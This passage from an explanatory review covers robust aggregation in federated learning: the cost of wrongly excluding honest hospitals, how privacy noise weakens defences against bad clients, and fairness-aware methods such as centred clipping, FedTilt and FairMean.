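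Wrongly excluding a client can do more damage than an attack. When the largest hospital in the heart data attacked a system protected by the unweighted median, accuracy fell by about 19 points. Malkani repeated the training without that hospital and found that the loss of its honest data explained the whole drop. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that a falsely accused client may have its reputation damaged, be excluded from later projects and lose payments.

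Privacy noise makes bad clients harder to filter out. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of rare-class cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Under attack, FedAvg scored 0.03 and a robust method scored 0.39, but adding privacy noise to the robust method reduced its score to 0.12. The noise disturbs the ordering of values that the trimmed mean depends on, and the method's advantage narrowed once ε fell below about 10.

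Some designs try to combine robustness with fairness. Malkani recommends centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a reference point instead of discarding them. With equal weights, it did almost no harm when all hospitals were honest, though it still gave the Swiss hospital only 64% of an equal share. *FedTilt* (2025) reduces the effect of outlying examples while keeping clients' results close together. In a toy test with two clients, outliers no longer shifted the boundary between the two classes. This helps with stray records, but the test did not include a client that lies consistently.

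*FairMean* (2026) deals with clients that supply wrong labels. In tests on two sets of images, two of the ten clients had false labels. *FairMean* achieved the highest accuracy for the worst-served honest client under every attack, and the smallest differences between honest clients. However, it leaves honest differences between clients to future work, and these are common among demographic groups.
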